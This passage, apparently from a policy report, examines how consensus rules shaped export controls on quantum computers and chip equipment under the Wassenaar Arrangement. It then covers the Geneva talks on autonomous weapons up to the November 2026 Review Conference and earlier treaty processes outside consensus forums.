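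The consensus rule probably did more than any wider disagreement to block the quantum and chip controls. When the United States adopted them nationally, it described them as having "broad technical agreement" among its partners, and many of those partners adopted nearly the same text. The proposals would very likely have passed under majority voting. A vote at the Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, would not have made Pakistan give up fissile material.

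The evidence on Russia's role is thinner than confident accounts suggest. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked the quantum proposals, relying on a public remark by Alan Estevez, an American official. Some of the delay also began before the invasion. The members had been discussing controls on emerging technologies for several years, and because of the pandemic they held no plenary between 2019 and late 2022, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

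At the end of 2025, the blocked items were still not on the Wassenaar list. South Korea was due to chair the next plenary, on the group's thirtieth anniversary, in Vienna in December 2026. No outcome appeared to be public by 5 December 2026.

### National lists from 2024

Governments that had agreed on the technical details began to adopt the blocked controls on their own. Spain issued an order in May 2023. France followed on 2 February 2024, then the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan updated their lists between mid-August and early September, and Norway in October. Switzerland added quantum technologies in 2025 (Choucair, 2025, *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies*).

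The EU was slower to act as a bloc. National lists worked badly inside its single market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European commissioner for trade, explained in 2024 that a company could move goods freely from a member state that controlled them to one that did not, and export them from there. In May 2024 EU ministers discussed a legal framework for adopting controls that Russia had vetoed in Wassenaar. Member states agreed in June 2025 that common controls were feasible and necessary. On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added the national entries to the EU list through a delegated regulation, a type of law that it can adopt itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

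With that regulation, by this count, at least 33 of the 42 Wassenaar members had acted on the blocked technologies: the 26 EU members, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. The other nine are Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine, some of which may have adopted similar controls separately. This took about two and a half years from the Spanish order, within the three years that a Wassenaar listing can take. So the veto may not have delayed these governments much once they decided to go ahead without Russia.

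A Wassenaar entry would still have reached more countries. In a *General Debate Statement* to a conference on the arms trade, Molnár (2026), the head of the group's secretariat, noted that it offers its lists free of charge to any country and holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar lists, according to CSIS. But the EU list includes the items that were blocked from the Wassenaar list, so it may now be the more useful model for governments that want to be up to date.

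### The American licence exception

The United States adopted a list of controls in its rule of 6 September 2024, which also gave other countries a reason to adopt the same controls. The rule covers quantum computers and their components, equipment for making advanced chips, metal 3D printing, and the technology for GAAFET, a transistor design used in very advanced processors. An American exporter needs a licence to send any of these items to any country, including close allies.

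A new exception, called Implemented Export Controls, removes the licence requirement for countries that have put equivalent controls on the same item. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. A country can be exempt for quantum computers but not for chip equipment. The exception also covers shipments between qualifying countries, so a firm in one can send an American-made item on to another without a US licence.

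| Destination | What an American exporter needs |
|---|---|
| A country that the Bureau's table lists for that item | No licence |
| Other members of Wassenaar, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine | A licence, which the Bureau will normally grant |
| Countries that the US treats as security concerns or puts under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia | A licence, which the Bureau will normally refuse |
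| All other countries | A licence, which the Bureau decides case by case |

The Bureau sets out these conditions in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), and Mondaq's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items* identifies the favoured group in the second row. Some older exceptions also remain available, such as those for certain government uses.

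Japan, for example, moved up the table in September 2024. It was already in the second row, so an American firm that applied to send it a listed item would probably have received a licence after a wait. Japan expanded its own controls on 8 September. On 17 September the Bureau made Japan, Denmark and Finland eligible for the licence exception for the items they controlled, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). From then on American exporters needed no licence for those shipments.

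Reserving this benefit for members can help a coalition grow, but it depends on the United States making things that others want to buy. By late 2024, CSIS had counted eleven countries that had introduced or announced similar controls, nine of them in Europe, and 24 technologies to which the exception could apply. Several of these countries had acted before the American rule existed, so the exception cannot have persuaded them.

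The Bureau checks whether the controls a country lists have technical parameters equivalent to those of US controls, but the published conditions do not require the country to refuse licences for the same buyers. A partner could in principle qualify and still approve sales to China, which would leave the United States with the same problem it had with ASML in 2018. Any country can try to qualify, but the United States alone judges whether its controls are equivalent. It can also change the table without a vote, whereas any Wassenaar member can block a change to the common list.

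American law still treats the exception as second best to multilateral control. In the same rule, the government acknowledges that the United States must try to have these items added to the multilateral list. Its later conduct seems inconsistent with that duty. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI.

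### One quantum computer on several lists

The entry for quantum computers shows how closely the national lists match. According to Base's *ECCN 4A906*, the American version starts with machines that have 34 to 99 working, connected qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and an error rate of no more than one in 10,000 in a standard two-qubit operation. A 50-qubit machine needs a licence if it makes one error in 20,000 operations, but not if it makes one in 1,000. A 30-qubit machine doesn't need one, however accurate it is. Further bands cover larger machines, up to sizes that nobody could build when governments wrote the lists.

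France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada all restrict exports of quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. Germany adopted a similar limit in July 2024. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research network DFN, took the controls' identical wording as a sign of secret negotiations. SIPRI's later account suggests a simpler explanation, that the governments had been discussing the text in Wassenaar and adopted it nationally when Russia blocked it there.

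But the controls took effect on different dates. French exporters of such a machine needed a licence starting in February 2024, while the EU-wide entry took effect 21 months later. For part of that time, some EU countries had no control of their own, which left open the loophole that Dombrovskis described, though he gave no example of a quantum computer exported through it.

National rules also differ in what they cover besides quantum computers themselves. Germany's include circuits designed to work below 4.5 kelvin, near absolute zero, where many quantum computers operate. The American rule also covers related equipment, materials, software and technical knowledge. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Applied strictly, this would have stopped many Chinese researchers from working in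 American quantum laboratories. The Bureau instead gave employers a general licence to share quantum technology with such staff, as long as they keep records and report each year. A company may therefore teach a Chinese citizen in its American laboratory how to build a quantum computer, though it almost certainly could not ship one to China. The Bureau said it wanted to avoid disrupting research, and asked for comments on whether to end the licence.

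The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), reporting an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes the resulting systems as largely harmonised but legally separate. Keeping them harmonised will be harder than creating them. Governments copied an existing text, but if better machines make the 34-qubit threshold seem low, each government will have to decide when to raise it and by how much.

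### "Wassenaar minus one"

American and European officials began to discuss a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024. The phrase can mean expelling Russia, founding a new group without it, or leaving the existing group alone and adopting parallel national controls.

Expulsion would need Russia's consent, so it is unrealistic. The other members could try to ignore Russia's objection, as the chair of the Cancún climate conference did with Bolivia's. But CSIS warns that attempts to exclude Russia could alienate other members and turn consensus minus one into "minus several". India and Türkiye, both Wassenaar members, have kept up trade with Russia, so the concern is reasonable.

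A new group could start with states that already agree, but it would need members, a purpose and procedures, and governments would have to add it to national laws that now refer to Wassenaar's lists. CSIS reports that experts consider a new institution impractical for most governments, and SIPRI notes that proposals for one have gained little support. The biggest obstacle is probably that a group founded by a few American allies to control chips and quantum computers would be hard to present as anything other than a coalition against China, whereas Wassenaar's members can say that their controls apply to everyone.

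Many governments do not want export controls to explicitly target China. European allies fear that this would provoke Beijing and damage trade and investment, according to CSIS. One commentator told The Star that Wassenaar's most advanced industrial economies see China as "an important market, not a threat". Brockmann and Héau found in 2023 that the controls on chip equipment that small groups of countries adopted outside the common framework had tended to follow earlier American measures in targeting China. SIPRI argues that controls aimed at particular states, or serving only strategic interests, risk making all export controls look less legitimate, including those meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

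Most governments have adopted parallel controls, which avoid that argument because each government can give its own reasons and decide its own licences. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the growing number of national controls directly to the Russian veto, but also found no significant effort to dismantle the existing groups during 2025. Experts from most of these countries still compare drafts at Wassenaar's technical meetings. The parallel controls therefore depend on the body they were meant to work around, and the national lists would probably diverge if those meetings stopped.

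Industry groups largely agree on the problem but propose different remedies. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that deadlock in Wassenaar had led to more unilateral and inconsistent decisions. VDMA, which represents over 3,600 engineering companies, wanted governments to adopt the controls they had discussed in Wassenaar whatever Russia did, while two Swedish industry groups asked for a separate EU regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU worried that smaller firms may struggle to follow several sets of conflicting rules. The 2025 EU list partly addresses this complaint by giving companies in the EU one list to check, but they still have to deal with British, Swiss, Japanese and American rules if they trade with those countries.

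Researchers have a different objection, that governments have not explained their thresholds. DFN complained that Germany gave no valid reasons for its limits, which also cover machines too weak for practical use. Britain cited national security and would not elaborate. Canada's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024) gives somewhat more explanation. It argues that hostile states could use quantum computers to obtain sensitive government information, and could use some chip equipment to find weaknesses in semiconductor devices and then tamper with the devices or copy them. The first argument is a reason to control powerful quantum computers, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 34 qubits.

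### Evidence on leakage

Russia's absence does little to weaken these controls, because Russia is not a major supplier of advanced chip equipment or quantum computers. In the leakage calculation, the coalition's share of supply is nearly the same without Russia. A refusal by the Netherlands or Japan would weaken the controls much more, because their companies make equipment that Chinese chipmakers find very hard to replace.

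China is the most important country outside the arrangement. RUSI, a British defence research institute, found that export controls had accelerated China's efforts to make its own dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum processors, and the microwave connections between them. Before the controls, Chinese laboratories could buy foreign equipment and had little reason to try local products. Once they lost access, they had to work with Chinese suppliers and help them improve. RUSI expected these suppliers to start exporting to Europe before long. If they do, the controls will have helped create competitors to the companies whose exports they restrict.

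RUSI also traces the foundations of that industry to years of government support and to signs as early as 2018 that American controls were coming, so the 2024 controls cannot explain all of its growth. The evidence shows that China is replacing imports, but not how much of the controls' effect has been lost. If a Chinese-made refrigerator arrives two years late and works less well than an imported one, the controls have still partly succeeded for the states that wanted to slow China down.

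Controlled chips can also reach China through third countries. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. The US Commerce Department's new interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule makes exceptions for American companies. It also restricts exports to data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A list of controlled goods does not prevent those companies from using the chips over the internet, because no controlled item crosses China's border.

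Washington can take a harsher approach to partners that do not cooperate by applying its own rules to foreign products made with American technology, as it did against the Chinese company Huawei. CSIS thinks Washington may do so again if partners do not adopt equivalent controls. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, proposes working with partner states to extend American restrictions to their exports of chip-making equipment. Some American observers think this would probably fail unless the United States resumes serious negotiations with those states.

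### The control on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members can also agree on a flawed control. In December 2013 they added systems for monitoring internet traffic and tools for breaking into computers to the control list, hoping to stop companies from selling them to governments that would use them against their own citizens. They defined "intrusion software" broadly, as software that evades a device's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The control covered the tools for making and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

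Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often write code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then send the details to the program's maker so it can be fixed. If the maker is in another country, the message could count as an export and need a licence, while attackers continue to use the flaw. Companies including Google and Facebook feared the rules would make security problems harder to find and fix, according to Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. After strong objections to a draft American rule in 2015, the US government withdrew it and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

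Correcting the mistake took four years, even though Russia was not yet obstructing the group as it has since 2022. A government can correct a mistake in its own national list in weeks, though its list will then differ from everyone else's. Consensus did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because officials negotiated the text largely without the people who would have to work under it. Governments have since added voluntary rules on commercial hacking tools.

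### The missile and nuclear supplier groups

Russia also belongs to two older groups that control exports by consensus, where it has blocked the choice of chairs. The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 members and covers missiles, large drones and their parts. The EEAS reports that it held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. It also published no statements that year, and nine EU countries are still waiting to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 members, did meet in 2025 but reached a deadlock over its next plenary chair. It did confirm Argentina to perform the chair's functions until the end of 2026.

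Brockmann and Héau anticipated this problem in 2023, when Brazil was chairing both groups for much of the same period because Russia would accept very few of the governments that had volunteered. Both groups can still do technical work without a permanent chair, and the nuclear group added three processes for making heavy water to its list that year. But a group that cannot hold a plenary has no regular occasion to adopt decisions.

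The Australia Group, which controls materials for chemical and biological weapons, works by consensus like Wassenaar, but Russia is not among its 43 members. Australia is its permanent chair, so no member can block the appointment of a chair, and the group held its 2025 plenary as planned. Its list changes have still been modest. In 2023 it added one chemical and adjusted an entry on gas detectors. Removing Russia from Wassenaar would therefore end one veto, but the remaining members might still be slow to agree on new controls.

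The United States has loosened how it applies a rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime without changing the rule's text. Members are supposed to refuse, except on rare occasions, to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The limit was set when the main concern was missiles carrying nuclear warheads, but it also covers large surveillance and combat drones that many governments now want to buy. After failing to win consensus for a change, the United States announced in 2020 that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. In 2025 it went further and decided to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft. Other members could not veto either decision, because each government applies the guidelines through its own licensing system.

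## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person stepping in. Since 2013, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. They now have an agreed description of the weapons and a list of principles. In November 2026, most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia would not accept a text containing the word "negotiate".

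### The convention and its protocols

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its main text contains only general provisions. The bans and limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. Supporters of early rules on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on lasers, because governments agreed on it in 1995, before such lasers had come into general use. The latest protocol, on leftover explosives, dates from 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's figure of 30 years without a new weapons law, which leaves out the 2003 protocol.

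The parties decide both procedure and substance by consensus, and they cannot vote if consensus fails. But Russia or the United States could have declined to join any protocol the others wrote, so neither needed a veto to avoid new obligations.

By 2025 the parties were struggling to hold even routine meetings. That September three regional groups reported that they could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat took the job on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and hold no general debate, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The Eastern European group also gave up its turn to name the president of the 2026 Review Conference, and the post went to a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni.

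### From an informal meeting to a "set of elements"

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May. After two more meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, in December 2016. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the Review Conference in December 2021, the parties could not agree to start negotiations and extended the discussions.

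In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both work on that, since the instrument might be a protocol, a declaration or a list of guidelines. The group met for ten days a year for three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. From 2024 it worked on a single draft, the "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

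Support for turning that draft into a treaty grew. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Much of the argument had been about which weapons to include. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2025), the draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said shortly before the adoption that he understood the final version to cover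 any system capable of doing these things, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered wording about a system's purpose but had not adopted it.

The text also appears to make an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch defined as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have selected themselves. On that reading, the description would cover a drone sent to find and hit any tank in an area, because the machine selects which tank to attack, but probably not a drone sent against a particular column of tanks.

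The rest of the text affirms that the law of armed conflict applies and requires "control and human judgment" so that forces can comply with that law. It lists measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, including measures against bias, and affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. At a preparatory meeting a few days later, In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

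Other delegates at that meeting listed what the group had cut to get there. Ireland, Norway and Brazil regretted the loss of language requiring the weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their actions traceable. Traceability matters for the surviving principle of accountability because, if a drone hits an ambulance, investigators can hardly assign responsibility without a record of what the system detected and why it fired. The group also dropped references to ethics and requirements for a fresh legal review after a weapon is modified and for a human to authorise major changes to its mission or targets.

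The bans became weaker too. Before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged delegates to keep the draft's prohibitions. Afterwards it regretted that the group had not retained a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and said the final text mostly recalled general principles of existing law. The ICRC and campaigners also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the text does not include one.

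Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said more mildly that the group had run out of time on some subjects. Both accounts can be true, since the group could not settle a subject in its final days if even one delegation held out.

Even the text that survived has less agreement behind it than "consensus" suggests. Türkiye said it would join the consensus, but stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that "human judgment" did not mean constant direct control. It also held that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, although most of the other parties wanted it to be one.

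### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

Russia said in September that existing law is sufficient. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Russia supported a new mandate for the expert group as a forum for discussion and called talks in any other forum counterproductive.

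The United States also wanted to keep talking. It asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armed forces apply the law. At the Review Conference it proposed five more years of work on optional guidelines, as Stanciuc reports from NPR's coverage. The American case has some substance, because governments disagree about what existing law already requires of a commander who launches such a weapon, and a treaty written before they settle this could be vague. But after a decade of discussion, five more years would also have suited a country that was developing the weapons. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before.

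Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama took the opposite view. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year.

China said little beyond supporting the development of rules within the convention and hoping for a "mutually acceptable mandate". It did not say whether those rules should be legally binding. India wanted more deliberation and opposed any parallel set of rules outside the convention.

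European governments were divided. Besides the three in the group of seven, Norway and Switzerland sought a binding instrument and would have accepted non-binding parts alongside it. France also called for a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules. Russia and the United States did most of the objecting, which allowed these other opponents of a treaty to stay fairly quiet.

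### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The trouble started the week before, on 12 and 13 November, when the parties to two of the existing protocols held their annual meetings and both ended without an agenda. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty, gives the fullest account in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026). The EU, an observer since 1995, had been using its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia said it would agree to the agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, avoided politics, and stopped speaking if any party complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to the conditions.

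When the Review Conference opened, Russia blocked its agenda as well. The parties got around the veto by meeting informally behind closed doors. Russia had asked for limits on when the EU could speak, and the closed meetings excluded the EU altogether, along with the other observers.

The delegates started from a draft by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on new weapons. It proposed fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The table tracks the draft's wording from there, based on the reconstruction in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

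| Time | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then a partly binding instrument, presumably a protocol; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
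| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

By 2:00 the supporters of a treaty had already stopped insisting on one, accepting the word "instrument", which could mean a voluntary code. Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text within an hour and a half. Delegates in the corridors said that Moscow had not authorized the Russian team to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, no concession on content could have kept "negotiate" in the text.

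Only Løvold's account describes the intermediate drafts, and some of it is hearsay. Other reports confirm the beginning and end of that account. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and says complaints of obstruction were mainly about Russia. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

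Russia also had something to lose from failure. The expert group's old mandate had run out, so without a new one the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons, and supporters of a treaty would have had a strong reason to pursue it elsewhere. That gave the majority some leverage, but the threat to leave was weak because some of the states making it had already said they would rather stay. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, had warned in September against moving them out of the convention, and South Korea and India had also argued against splitting the work.

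Under the final mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument under international humanitarian law. JURIST explains that the group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni's government called the mandate a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that tired negotiators thought it was better than nothing and a sign that the UN's disarmament process could still work.

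It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The group must now draft an instrument, not just the elements of one. But a single state can still block the text in the group or, if the group agrees on it, block its adoption as a protocol.

### What a vote would have changed

The disputed word would probably have won a majority if states had voted on it. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. The text that Russia refused three weeks later, at 2:00 in the morning, called for much the same thing, so in this case the consensus rule blocked it.

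American policy has changed over these votes. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four with eleven abstentions. The United States voted for that resolution but was among the opponents by October 2026. India, which had voted against it, was no longer an opponent by then.

The vote of 163 is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a government could vote for "an instrument" and still oppose a binding one, as several American allies apparently did. Campaigners compiled the count of 98 states "open to negotiating", which is a loose category. Still, 98 is about three-quarters of the convention's membership, so a majority vote would very likely have produced a mandate for a protocol.

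The convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then convene a conference open to every state if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. Panama raised this option in September, and Stop Killer Robots had recommended it in case the Review Conference failed. But Article 8 does not state that a majority could also adopt the protocol, and the first dispute at the conference might well be over its voting rule.

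Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join a treaty adopted by vote. Singapore described the problem in September, saying that a binding instrument would be the "gold standard" but hardly effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. China's statements in 2026 leave unclear whether it would join.

How much their absence would matter depends on what the treaty required. A state that expects to fight Russia would be reluctant to give up a class of weapon that Russia kept. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a remotely piloted drone and one that chooses its own target can look identical from outside, and a software update may turn one into the other.

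Rules on testing, predictability and record-keeping depend less on what the other side does. An army that tests its weapons properly is less likely to hit its own troops or a hospital, whether or not its enemy does the same. Such rules take time and money, and a state at war may think it can spare neither. But a treaty among, say, 100 states could set a standard for their own arms makers, and perhaps for foreign firms that wanted to sell to them. Its members could agree on the provisions that the expert group deleted in September, since no state outside the treaty could block them.

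Pressure to try this increased after the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for states to take the issue elsewhere. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modeled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

### Autonomous weapons in current wars

Whether armies already use autonomous weapons depends on how one defines them. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but not on a wide scale. Stop Killer Robots goes further, saying that forces are now deploying such weapons, for example in Ukraine. In a much-discussed earlier case, a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator,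 but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets.

In Ukraine, drone pilots commonly pick a target on a screen and let software steer the drone over the last stretch, in case jamming cuts the connection. Under In den Bosch's reading of the agreed text, that drone would probably not count as autonomous, because a person selected the target. It probably would count if it could also search for a new target by itself after losing contact, since the description depends on what a system can do.

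Software that only recommends targets falls outside the description. Israeli forces in Gaza reportedly used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters, and officers then decided whether to strike. Stop Killer Robots links this broader kind of military AI to reports of serious harm to civilians in Gaza and in American operations in Iran. A protocol based on the September text would not cover such software even if every military power ratified it.

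Two more years of talks also give armies time to build autonomous weapons into their equipment and training, and governments rarely give up a weapon they already rely on. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026 for roughly this reason.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Non-binding agreements cover military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. During the first summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. No state could block any of these agreements, because each government decided for itself whether to endorse them.

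| Text | Governments endorsing it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| Political Declaration, launched February 2023 | 58 by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | China, Russia and India |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, Seoul, September 2024 | 61, including the United States | China; the hosts again did not invite Russia |
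| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | The United States and China |

Support at the summits fell as the texts became more detailed. China endorsed the general call of 2023 but declined the more practical document of 2024, and in 2026 the United States also withheld its support. The change of government in Washington probably explains the American decision more than the wording does. The decline suggests that removing the veto does not resolve the disagreement, because a major power can refuse to endorse a voluntary text it dislikes.

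Governments can also weaken a text when no consensus rule applies. The first version of the Political Declaration called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the revised version it issued with its first group of partners in November 2023.

In other respects the Declaration goes further than the Geneva text. It asks states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and to document each system's design so that their own defence staff can audit it. These measures come close to the requirements for reliability and traceability that the expert group deleted in 2026. The United States had therefore recommended voluntary measures, some of which the CCW could not agree on even in a text without legal force. But the Declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties,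 and its auditors would work for the armed forces that use the weapons.

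## Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade after talks failed to reach consensus

The landmine and cluster munition treaties, which some now propose as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons, both began after talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) disappointed the states that wanted a ban. Those states then negotiated outside the CCW. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty stayed inside the United Nations. When three states blocked consensus on the text in 2013, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote.

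### The Ottawa process on landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In May 1996 the CCW parties agreed on stricter rules for these mines but did not ban them. The rules prohibited mines that detectors cannot find, and required most mines outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy themselves after a set time. States could take up to nine years to comply with some of these requirements.

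Only about 40 governments supported a full ban then, so it might have failed even under majority voting. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with a request to return within 14 months to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the first draft. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, whose members could not agree on a mandate.

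Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, permission to keep anti-personnel mines packed with anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until it got these terms. The other delegations refused, the United States dropped its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day without a vote. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

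### The Oslo process on cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters explosive submunitions over a wide area. Many fail to explode on impact and can kill people years later. In November 2006, about 25 CCW parties called for negotiations on these weapons, but the full group agreed only to more discussion. Norway immediately announced a separate process. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention. The rules again allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and again the states adopted the text without voting. That December, 94 states signed it in Oslo.

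Governments that might have stayed out still had bargaining power. Britain, France and Germany owned cluster munitions and expected to fight alongside the United States, which would not join. The final text exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable it if it fails. It also lets parties take part in military operations with states that still use cluster munitions. These concessions weakened the ban, but they helped bring in Britain, which had used the weapons in Iraq in 2003.

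CCW members tried again in 2011, when the United States backed a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the Oslo treaty, objected that it would make newer ones look legitimate, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus. The Oslo supporters had negotiated their treaty outside the CCW because any state could block agreement there. They now used that same power to protect their stronger standard, but this left the largest owners of cluster munitions without even a weak limit.

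### The Arms Trade Treaty

In 2006 the General Assembly began work on a treaty to regulate arms exports. Three years later the United States agreed to support negotiations on condition that they worked by consensus. A first conference ended in July 2012 without agreement, after the United States and others asked for more time. On 28 March 2013, at the end of a second conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Syria complained that the text did not ban arms supplies to armed groups fighting governments, as did Russia and India. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no agreed definition of consensus, but Russia refused.

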